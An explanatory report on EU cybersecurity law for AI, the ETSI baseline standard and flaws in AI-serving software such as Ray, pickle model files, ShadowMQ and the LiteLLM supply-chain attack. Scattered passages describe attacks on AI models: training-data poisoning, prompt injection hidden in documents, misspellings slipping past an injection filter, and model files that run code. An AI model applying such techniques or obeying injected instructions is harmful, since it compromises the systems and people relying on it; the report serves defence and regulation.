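A company that builds an open-weight model into a product it sells is the manufacturer of the whole product and must handle flaws in every component, including the model. Five years is a long time to support a model when developers release better ones every few months. The company may stop fixing an old version if customers can move to the latest one at no cost, but SCHUTZWERK counts new hardware as a cost, so the company has to keep the old model secure if the next one needs a more powerful GPU than customers own. It may have to do this alone, because the model's developer can publish a safer version but can't update the copies people have already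 downloaded.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Robust systems must cope with errors and faults, and measures for this can include backups and fail-safe plans. The security requirements list several attacks that ordinary product rules don't. In data poisoning, an attacker might add fake CVs to the training data so that the software learns to favour a certain phrase. In an adversarial attack, an applicant might word a real CV to trick the finished model. In a confidentiality attack, someone might extract other applicants' details from the model.

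Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act deems a high-risk AI system that is also a product under that Act to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided it meets two conditions. The system must meet Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the maker's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker of the recruitment software therefore still has to address data poisoning, but it can handle both laws in one risk assessment and, usually, one conformity procedure. It must prove accuracy and robustness separately.

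European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to explain how makers can meet Article 15's security requirements. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers organisational and technical measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, deceptive inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's catalogue entry. The recruitment company will need other standards for its logins, updates and servers. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI, is not a substitute for prEN 18282 under Article 15.

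The draft is also late. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for the public enquiry, in which national bodies comment on a draft, but the enquiry began on 7 May 2026. A company that follows the draft is not yet presumed to comply with the AI Act.

### The AI Act's duty to protect the most capable models

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty covers models offered only through an API, which the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover, as well as research clusters. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't count as complying with this duty, because Article 12 of that Act refers only to high-risk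 systems.

The law leaves the meaning of "adequate" to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code's security chapter, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. This threat model makes the company's claim easier to test than a general promise of security.

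The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. A company should keep a record of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and restrict physical access to the data centres that hold them. It should limit how many people and programs can access the weights, screen staff with access, and bring in outsiders to test its defences. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The code does not specifically require protection against the most capable state agencies, so two signers could both follow it and still have very different levels of security.

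The commitment ends when the company publishes the weights, since there is then nothing left to steal. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. This second exemption is reasonable for theft, because a thief would gain little. But it will cover more closed models as open ones improve, and customers of those models still need protection from intruders who might read their data or change the model's answers.

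### NIS2 and the operators of cloud services and data centres

NIS2 regulates organisations rather than products. It covers medium-sized and larger cloud and data-centre companies, and a company that sells a hosted model will often count as a cloud provider. These companies must manage risks across all the systems they use to provide their services, through measures including backups, disaster recovery, access control and checks on suppliers. Their directors must approve the measures and can be liable for failures.

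This makes NIS2 the closest of the three laws to a resilience law for hosted AI. A breach at a cooling supplier or a failed backup generator is relevant under NIS2 even if the model and its software have no flaws. Companies must also report significant incidents, again with an early warning within 24 hours. Under the Commission's detailed rules, these include any complete outage of a cloud service that lasts more than 30 minutes, whether or not an attacker was involved.

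NIS2 is weaker against harms that don't interrupt the service or show up as incidents. It has no equivalent of Annex I's list of product properties, so a provider could have excellent backups and still sell an agent with unsafe default permissions. NIS2 is also a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

A company that sells an app with its own hosted model may have duties under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, and could have to report the same attack under each. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications.

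### The dates after the latest amendments

Article 15 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone it, largely because the standards weren't ready. They left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and the dates in the Cyber Resilience Act did not change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 duties for new models with systemic risk |
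| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 55 duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

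Software makers may have an incentive to release versions before the main requirements apply. In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats all copies of a software version as placed on the market when the maker first offers it. However many people download it later, a version that goes on sale on 10 December 2027 could therefore avoid those requirements until its first substantial modification, which won't take long if the software changes often.

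### Cost, late standards and paperwork

Small makers have the best case against the Cyber Resilience Act. If a two-person company earned €60,000 a year from an app and spent €6,000 on the risk assessment and documents, it would lose 10% of its revenue. A company that earned €60 million could spend ten times as much and lose only 0.1%. The Commission estimated in 2022 that the law would cost companies about €29 billion in total and save €180 billion to €290 billion a year by preventing incidents. The savings depend on how many attacks better products would prevent, which was largely a guess. Much of the money would also go to customers rather than the makers who bear the costs.

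Under the law, authorities must consider a company's size when they set a fine, and they can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. SCHUTZWERK notes that the guidance pays particular attention to small companies and includes 67 examples, though reading its 84 pages is a burden for a two-person company. Giving small companies more help with the documents would be better than exempting them fully, because a small company's router can be as useful to an attacker as a large company's.

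The complaint about late standards is also fair. The Commission's timetable for the Cyber Resilience Act allowed some of the general standards to arrive as late as 30 October 2027, six weeks before the law applies. Companies can comply without harmonised standards, but they have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. The delay is worst for makers of important products such as browsers, who would need an outside assessor if no suitable standard existed. Postponing the law again would reduce that problem but reward slow work on the standards and leave customers with insecure products for longer.

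The paperwork's value depends on what inspectors do with it. A written risk assessment can force a maker to justify a decision, and SCHUTZWERK reports that neither cost nor the maker's own tolerance for risk is sufficient justification. But industrial products with security certificates have still accepted unsigned programs, and a CE mark based on self-assessment is weaker evidence than most certificates. Authorities would learn more by buying products and trying to break into them than by reading paperwork. The Commission doesn't have to publish its first evaluation of the Act until December 2030, and it will need figures on exploited flaws from before 2027 to tell whether products have improved.

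## The European baseline standard for AI cybersecurity

EU law requires "appropriate" or "adequate" security and leaves much of the detail to standards. One general European standard for AI is already finished, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It sets minimum security requirements for nearly any AI system that someone intends to deploy. The standard is voluntary and doesn't replace prEN 18282, the unfinished standard for the AI Act. iTeh Standards, an online standards shop, lists prEN 18282 for publication in January 2027.

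An organisation that follows EN 304 223 carefully should know what its AI system consists of, who is responsible for each part and what to do after an attack, but it is much less clear that the system will be hard to attack.

### From guidelines to standard

The text goes back to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's NCSC and America's CISA published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The guidelines describe what a careful provider does in four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They keep CISA's idea that the maker should bear the burden of security. Users usually can't see enough of an AI system to judge its risks, so NCSC and CISA wanted providers to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain.

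In May 2024, the UK government proposed a code of practice with 12 principles, which it planned to turn into a global standard. DSIT, the government's technology department, received 123 responses, and 80% of respondents supported the plan. However, the trade association techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. The government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) in January 2025. The code had a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and came with an implementation guide because respondents had asked for more detail.

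ETSI then reused the provisions almost word for word. It published them as a technical specification in April 2025, with notes on how the code's roles relate to those in the AI Act (ETSI, 2025). It adopted them as a European standard on 8 December 2025, after a vote by national standards organisations, and announced the adoption on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

The most important changes came earlier, between the guidelines and the code. Under the guidelines, providers should make the most secure setting the default or, ideally, the only option. They should also turn on automatic updates by default, provide audit logs at no extra charge, and, where plausible, use programming languages that reduce or eliminate known classes of vulnerability. Providers that import someone else's model should treat the file as untrusted code, scan it and isolate it. None of these recommendations became a specific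 provision of the code or the standard, although a general duty to follow secure supply-chain processes might cover imported models. A vendor could probably ship an assistant with its safest settings switched off and still conform, provided it had assessed the risk and explained the settings.

In return, the code and the standard are easier to use in contracts than a description of good practice, because a buyer can refer to a numbered duty that belongs to a named role. Secure by default has also partly returned in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a separate specification for the computers that train and run models. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) describes the specification's aim as a "secure by default" platform for running models.

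### The 13 principles

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Since the standard is voluntary, its requirements bind only organisations that claim to follow it or have promised a customer they will. According to ETSI's companion guide, organisations are expected to follow each recommendation too, unless it is inappropriate for the system. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations.

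| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
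| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

In the design phase, an organisation must train its staff in AI threats and document why it needs an AI system before it builds one. It must give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, in line with the 1975 principle of least privilege. It must also analyse threats, but ETSI only recommends that the analysis cover attacks specific to AI. In one such attack, model inversion, an attacker works out details of the training data from the model's answers.

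Most of the provisions on human oversight are also recommendations, but an organisation that counts oversight as a safeguard must build and verify technical measures that make it work. The rule is sensible because a company could otherwise write "a doctor checks every output" in its risk assessment and do nothing to help the doctor spot mistakes.

The development phase has the most requirements. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI assets, separate the environments where they train models, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and test their recovery plans. A developer must also record where it got public training data, since people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording the web address and time of each download. If researchers later find that someone tampered with a website in March, the developer can check whether it copied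 the site that month.

Developers must also release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A customer can use the hash to check that a downloaded model is the one the developer released, though not that the model is safe.

Under the deployment requirements, organisations tell users how they handle user data, how to configure the system and where it is likely to fail. During maintenance, developers must provide security patches "where possible". When an organisation retires a model, it must involve whoever is responsible for the data and securely delete the applicable material.

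The standard's recommendations, which are optional, are concentrated among the provisions that would produce evidence of security. An operator must keep logs but doesn't have to analyse them. A developer must test a system before releasing it, but using independent testers and retesting after a major update are optional. ETSI's introduction gives prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own standard, but none of the 72 provisions names it. A companion report on generative AI, which ETSI described in January 2026 as upcoming, was to focus on deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so it may not cover prompt injection either.

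### Developers, system operators and data custodians

The 2023 guidelines used two roles, provider and user, but noted that supply chains were becoming more complicated. The standard defines three main roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys the model or system in its own infrastructure or maintains it. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it accurate and intact. One organisation can hold several roles.

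Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 50,000 of its own discharge letters, and runs it on its own servers to draft new letters for doctors to check. ETSI's companion guide, published in May 2025, includes similar examples. In one, a hospital builds a chatbot on another company's model. In another, a software company hosts an open model that it has fine-tuned to detect fraud.

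The hospital holds all three roles. It is a developer because it adapts the model by fine-tuning it, a system operator because it hosts the adapted model, and a data custodian because it controls the letters. The table shows some of its duties and how an assessor might check them.

| Duty | Hospital's role | What an assessor could do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI assets and their connections | All three | Compare the list with a scan of the network | Pass or fail |
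| Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Developer | Trace the running model back to the letters used to train it | Pass or fail |
| Log what users and the system do | System operator | Send a request and look for it in the log | Pass or fail |
| Limit the system's permissions to what it needs | Developer and system operator | Use the system's account to try to open payroll files | Mostly pass or fail |
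| Re-run evaluations on the downloaded model | Developer and system operator | Read the results and repeat one test | Pass or fail on whether it happened; judgment on its quality |
| Match the system's use to the sensitivity of its training data | Data custodian | Read the custodian's reasons | Judgment |
| Protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk | Developer | Review who can copy the fine-tuned weights | Judgment |
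| Withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Developer and system operator | Attack the system | Can fail, but can't conclusively pass |
| Securely delete data when retiring the model | Developer and system operator, with the data custodian | Search for leftover copies | Can fail, but can't conclusively pass |

Separating the roles works less well when one organisation holds them all. A developer must tell the system operator about threats it can't resolve, but at the hospital the same few engineers may do both jobs. The hospital could appoint a data custodian from outside the project, such as the person responsible for patient records. The standard requires developers to include an in-house custodian in discussions of what data the system needs.

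The model's original maker is also a developer, but it may have no contract with the hospital and no interest in the standard. ETSI concedes that some of the developer provisions apply less well to open-source models. If the model is poorly documented, the hospital must justify its choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the document with its users. It will probably have to do this for most open-weight models, since few makers publish their training data. The duty forces someone to decide whether the hospital can manage without the missing information.

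Some provisions fit the hospital badly. One says that non-public training data shall be present only in training and development environments. Taken literally, this would require the hospital to remove the 50,000 letters from its patient records, though ETSI presumably means the copies made for training. Even if those copies stay out of the live system, the model might carry patients' details into it, because language models can memorise parts of their training data. The most relevant safeguard is to test whether users can extract training data from the model's answers. ETSI only recommends this test, but it should be mandatory for a hospital, and data protection law may well require it.

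Patients don't have a clear place in the standard either. They aren't end-users, because only the staff use the system. The other category, "affected entities", covers people who are "not directly affected by AI systems", but a patient whose letter lists the wrong dose is directly affected. This looks like a drafting mistake. The same words appear in the UK code, the technical specification and the final standard.

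### Provisions without a pass mark

An organisation can track its progress on nearly all 72 provisions of the specification that preceded the European standard, but many don't define how much is enough for an assessor to consider them met. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* calls these provisions "trackable". That is more accurate than "clear, testable", which is how Hall, a UK official who worked on the standard, describes its requirements in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*.

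The most important example is the duty to design systems that withstand attacks. ETSI doesn't specify which attacks, how skilled or well funded the attacker is, or how often an attack may succeed. IEC 62443's security levels, though vague, at least describe the attacker. Because the ETSI standard has no threat model, a hospital could test its AI assistant against an amateur while its assessor expects it to withstand a criminal gang.

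Other provisions depend on words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "thorough". Some flexibility is necessary because the standard covers both hospitals and online shops. The companion guide makes some of these provisions more concrete. For example, it says that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, and that a small team can describe its risk assessments on a wiki page instead of adopting a formal framework. But the guide doesn't explain how to verify that an organisation conforms.

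The standard also lets system operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing safeguards. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter on this point, so a company that sells a product in the EU could follow this provision and still break the law.

### Paperwork or measured resistance

The main objection to the standard is that it prescribes processes and documents, and even an organisation with excellent documents can have a weak system. The hospital could complete its training courses, inventory, risk assessment and audit trail, and its model might still follow an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

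The usual reply is that there is no accepted way to measure how well a model resists attack. This is a serious problem. If the hospital hides instructions in 300 test letters and the model follows none of them, the hospital can be about 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that they succeed less than 0.01% of the time, the hospital would need about 30,000 test letters, and the model would again have to follow none of the hidden instructions.

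Even that would apply only to attacks like those in the test. A model update can also make the old results useless. ETSI (2026) acknowledged this when it launched a separate specification for continuous assessment, saying that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. A fixed pass mark might also do harm, because developers could train their models to resist the attacks in the official test and little else.

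So ETSI was probably right not to set a maximum attack success rate. But this doesn't explain why independent testing is optional. The standard could have required outside testers to attack each major version and report their methods, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. Buyers could then compare the results with some caution, and might eventually agree on a measure.

The reply also doesn't apply to the ordinary parts of an AI system, which assessors already know how to test. For example, an assessor can time how long the hospital takes to restore its assistant from a backup. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan but sets no time limit, and it only recommends being able to restore a "known good state". A baseline for every kind of system can't sensibly set a single limit, but it could require each operator to choose its own and prove that it can meet it.

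The documents are still useful, mainly for response and recovery, but they do little to make the first attack harder. When someone announces a flaw in a popular inference server, a hospital with a good inventory can find out in minutes whether it runs the affected version. An audit trail can show which letters a compromised model drafted, so doctors can check them.

### The American counterparts

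NIST addresses many of the same topics in several documents. It finalized SP 800-218A, its secure development profile for generative AI, in July 2024. The profile adds AI-specific tasks, such as checking training data for signs of poisoning, to the general development practices that the 2023 guidelines also drew on. It would help the hospital with fine-tuning but not with hosting, because NIST excluded the deployment and operation of AI systems from its scope.

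The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile is broader than the European standard because it also covers using AI for defence and preparing for attackers who use AI. Its outcomes, like ETSI's principles, are goals, and an organisation mostly decides for itself what is enough to meet them.

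NIST's control overlays would probably be the most useful to an assessor. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, a general catalogue of controls, to one kind of system. US federal agencies already use the catalogue, and NIST publishes assessment procedures for it. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. It released an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026, and a separate NIST draft covers data centres. The overlays are more specific than the European standard, but ETSI finished first and covered the whole life cycle, from design to disposal, in 16 pages.

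### Who uses the standard

National standards bodies have adopted EN 304 223, but this is weak evidence that anyone follows it, because adoption did not require companies to change anything. ETSI gave the bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. Slovenia's followed a week later, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

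Certification has made less progress. ETSI planned a further specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* said in January 2026 that it was still in development. iTeh Standards' page for EN 304 223 invites readers to contact accredited certification bodies, but these are sponsored listings. No organisation appears to have announced a certificate for EN 304 223 itself.

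Companies can already get certificates for a different AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) reports that a British defence AI company received one in May after an audit of its AI governance, which suggests some demand for AI certificates. Buyers will have to check which standard a certificate refers to, because good governance doesn't show that a particular model or server is secure.

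Hall hoped that organisations would cite EN 304 223 in procurement and supplier requirements, but there is little public evidence of this so far. According to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government said it would monitor the code's uptake and effectiveness to decide whether regulation was needed. The government doesn't appear to have published any results. In the meantime, a hospital that buys an AI system could copy the provisions into its contract and change "should" to "shall" for independent testing, log analysis and checks for leaked training data.

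## Flaws in the software that serves AI models

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers depends on software it didn't write. It downloads a model file, opens it with an inference server, and may use a framework that spreads the work over several machines and a gateway that passes requests to the right model. Since 2023, researchers or attackers have found ways to run their own code through each of these. The causes had little to do with AI. Developers left out a login, let the software accept unsafe data from the network, or gave a build tool access to passwords it didn't need.

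### Model files that run code

Most AI developers work in Python, and for years they usually saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls, which lets programmers save almost anything. But Python follows the instructions when it loads the file, so a malicious author can make the file run any program that the user could run, even if the user never starts the model.

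Websites that host models can scan pickle files for suspicious instructions, but scanners make mistakes. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) mentions scanners that flagged harmless model files. Scanning also has the same weakness as patching, because it catches bad files one at a time and leaves the format as dangerous as before.

Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, released a format called safetensors in 2022 to remove the danger. A safetensors file starts with text giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and cannot call a function that the file names. Like a parameterised query in a database, the format prevents data from running as a command. Model weights are only numbers, so storing them in a format that cannot run code sacrifices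 little.

Safetensors is now a standard format for new open-weight models, and Hugging Face's own libraries save models in it by default. However, *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. To make pickle files safer to load, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has accepted only a restricted set of pickle instructions by default since January 2025. An earlier version of that restricted mode had a flaw that let a malicious file run code anyway, which is a good reason to prefer a format that can't hold instructions.

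Safetensors only makes it safe to load a model's weights. Some models with unusual designs also come with Python code, and a user who agrees to run it trusts the author as much as with pickle. Models also come with templates, which format conversations the way the model expects. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a popular library, processed these templates without sandboxing them, so a model file could run code even if it contained no pickle. A file that is safe to load can also hold a model that someone has trained to write insecure programs.

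### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework that companies use to train and serve models. It runs the Python code that users send it across a cluster of machines. Until November 2025, the free version had no built-in way to check who was sending the code, so anyone who could reach its control page over the network could run code on every machine. This contradicts the 1975 principle of denying access by default.

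Researchers reported Ray's missing login in 2023. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, replied that it was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray exists to run other people's code and that users must keep it on a network that only trusted machines can reach. The company also feared that users would rely on a login and neglect network security. It promised to add a login eventually as a second layer of defence.

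Many users didn't keep Ray on a trusted network. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet grew from a few thousand, when their company Oligo first studied the problem, to more than 230,000 in November 2025. The increase is uncertain because some of the servers are honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and because Lumelsky and Elbaz elsewhere call the growth tenfold, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. But criminals did take over clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal data, and rival groups fought over the same machines. A conference talk abstract (OWASP, 2026) described the campaign as still active and expanding in June 2026.

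Anyscale responded to the first attacks in March 2024 with a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. But it didn't accept that there was a flaw, so it released no patch. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, still carries the label "disputed". A company that relies on patches for protection would have had none to install.

In November 2025, Ray 2.52 finally added a login based on a token, a shared secret that every machine and user must present. Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced that "secure-by-default is coming to Ray", but the login stayed off unless the user turned it on. The security firm VulnCheck treated this default as a new vulnerability and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The body that oversees vulnerability numbers had the entry withdrawn because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*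 (2025), it conflicted with the 2023 entry and wasn't valid under "the vendor's product security model". The first reason is fair, but the second lets a vendor have a weakness treated as intended behavior by declaring that the product belongs on a trusted network.

An attack in 2026 showed how little protection that declaration can offer. In August, CISA added a different Ray flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could reach a copy of Ray running on the laptop of a developer who visited the page. The laptop didn't have to be open to the internet, because the developer's browser was already inside the trusted area. Ray 2.52 had fixed the flaw nine months before CISA's listing, and turning on the token would also have blocked the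 attack.

Anyscale has since changed the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for clusters that run on one machine, although one common way of starting Ray still produces an open cluster, with a warning, if no token exists. Version 2.61 turns the login on for all clusters unless the user turns it off. Anyscale was right that a login isn't enough. The token never expires, and it crosses the network in plain text unless the user adds encryption, so the cluster still needs a protected network.

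### The flaw that inference servers copied

A large model often runs as several processes that send each other messages about what to do next. Many inference servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, so anyone who can send the server a message can run code on it.

Oligo Security found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on a connection that required no login. It then found nearly the same code in other companies' products, because programmers had copied it. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, opens with the note "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects for its own server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025.

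The design broke the principle of least privilege. The processes only needed to exchange numbers and text, but pickle let any message run arbitrary code. Some makers responded by removing that ability, while others left it in place.

| Software | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format | Removed |
| vLLM | May 2025: replaced the old engine with a safe one as the default | Removed from the default setup |
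| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: added a check that the sender holds a secret key | Contained |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | Removed |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 | Partly open |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No fix by November 2025 | Open |

NVIDIA's check blocks outsiders, but an intruder who takes over one process and finds the key could still run code in the others. A plain data format would greatly limit what that intruder could do.

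It's hard to tell how many servers were at risk. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says that some clearly belonged to inference servers in production. But plenty of unrelated software uses ZeroMQ, and an open connection doesn't show that the program behind it uses pickle. The severity of the Llama flaw is also open to dispute, since The Hacker News (2025) gives it two scores, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical).

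Copying also weakens the usual process for fixing flaws. When vLLM's maintainers fix a flaw, SGLang's maintainers get no automatic notice that their code has the same one. If both projects used a shared component, one fix could reach both through an ordinary update, but a bad update would spread just as easily.

Operators often run an inference server in a container, which should confine an attacker who takes over the server to that container. But containers that use GPUs need extra software to connect them to the hardware, and in July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's version of this software that let a malicious container take over the host machine. NVIDIA released a fix. On a machine that several customers share, such a flaw could expose all of them, regardless of how the inference server handles pickle.

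### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The code searched the user's machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a program LiteLLM used to scan its own code for vulnerabilities (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). Attackers had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM's build system automatically fetched the bad version and ran it in the same environment as everything else, where it could read the permanent keys for publishing new releases. A scanner needs to read the code but not the publishing keys, so this was another failure of least privilege.

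PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since it runs the registry and published a breakdown of the delay. The first report took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act on it.

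The number of victims is smaller than the number of downloads. Automated build systems may download the same package many times a day, and FutureSearch found that the malicious code in one of the two versions ran only if the user started the gateway part of LiteLLM. The other version had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine was overwhelmed. Some users noticed the attack early because of this, and it might have lasted longer without the bug.

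Whether a user got the malicious code depended largely on pinning, which means naming the exact version to install. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and the malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute. PyPI infers from these rates that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. A developer who had never heard of LiteLLM could have received the malicious code through one of these packages.

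According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its official container image was safe because the makers had pinned the image's contents, but they hadn't pinned their scanner. After the attack, they replaced the stolen keys, paused releases, and built a new system that runs tests, scans and publishing in separate environments. They released a clean version on 30 March and now sign their container images so users can check their origin.

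They also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces the permanent publishing key with a short-lived one that PyPI issues to a particular build process. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the attack, but that is probably too strong, because a malicious scanner in a shared environment might have stolen the short-lived key and used it at once. Separating the scanner from the publishing step matters at least as much. LiteLLM also couldn't have simply switched the feature on, because its builds ran on CircleCI, which PyPI doesn't list as supported.

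PyPI recommends that users adopt lock files, which record each package's version and fingerprint, and a cooldown that skips any release less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would easily have outlasted the LiteLLM attack. But it delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them, and it depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. If nearly everyone waited, PyPI would have to rely more on researchers who scan new releases and less on users noticing problems.

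Fast detection matters because stolen keys lead to further attacks. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days later, it hit telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, which stayed exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

### What developers of AI projects report

A few well-known incidents can't show whether ordinary software flaws are typical of AI systems. For broader evidence, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million developer discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, then used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They read a sample of 753 of these and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. One discussion could contain several of each.

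| Theme | Issues found | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The first two themes account for 84% of the issues. They include unsafe loading of files, mostly pickle, which came up 85 times. But Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly. Their largest category covers crashes caused by incompatible files or packages, which many engineers would call plain bugs. Without that category, the two themes' share is still 80%.

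The most common solutions were familiar ones, such as upgrading or replacing a vulnerable package, checking input, and correcting unsafe settings. Developers discussed confining risky code in a sandbox, but the complexity kept most from adopting one. To fix problems in the model itself, they mostly rewrote prompts or added filters, though some found that misspelled words got past a filter meant to catch prompt injection. The six solutions for data problems consisted of removing personal details and adding checks on the model's output.

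This fits Lai and Spring's view that makers should fix the ordinary vulnerabilities first, but doesn't prove it. The study counts what developers discuss, and they may mainly discuss the problems they know how to fix. It also starts from models that were on Hugging Face in January 2025, when far fewer people were using agents. Official vulnerability records would still be a worse guide, because only 320 of the 312,868 discussions were linked to one.

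### Who should secure a free project

Warnings are a poor substitute for safe defaults, although people who publish software for free can reasonably object to being told how to run it. Ray's developers had warned users to keep it off the internet, but every user had to find the warning, understand it and act on it, whereas the developers could change the default once. Nguyen and colleagues cite a report that more than 1,000 copies of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, were open to the public because users had blindly copied a start-up option.

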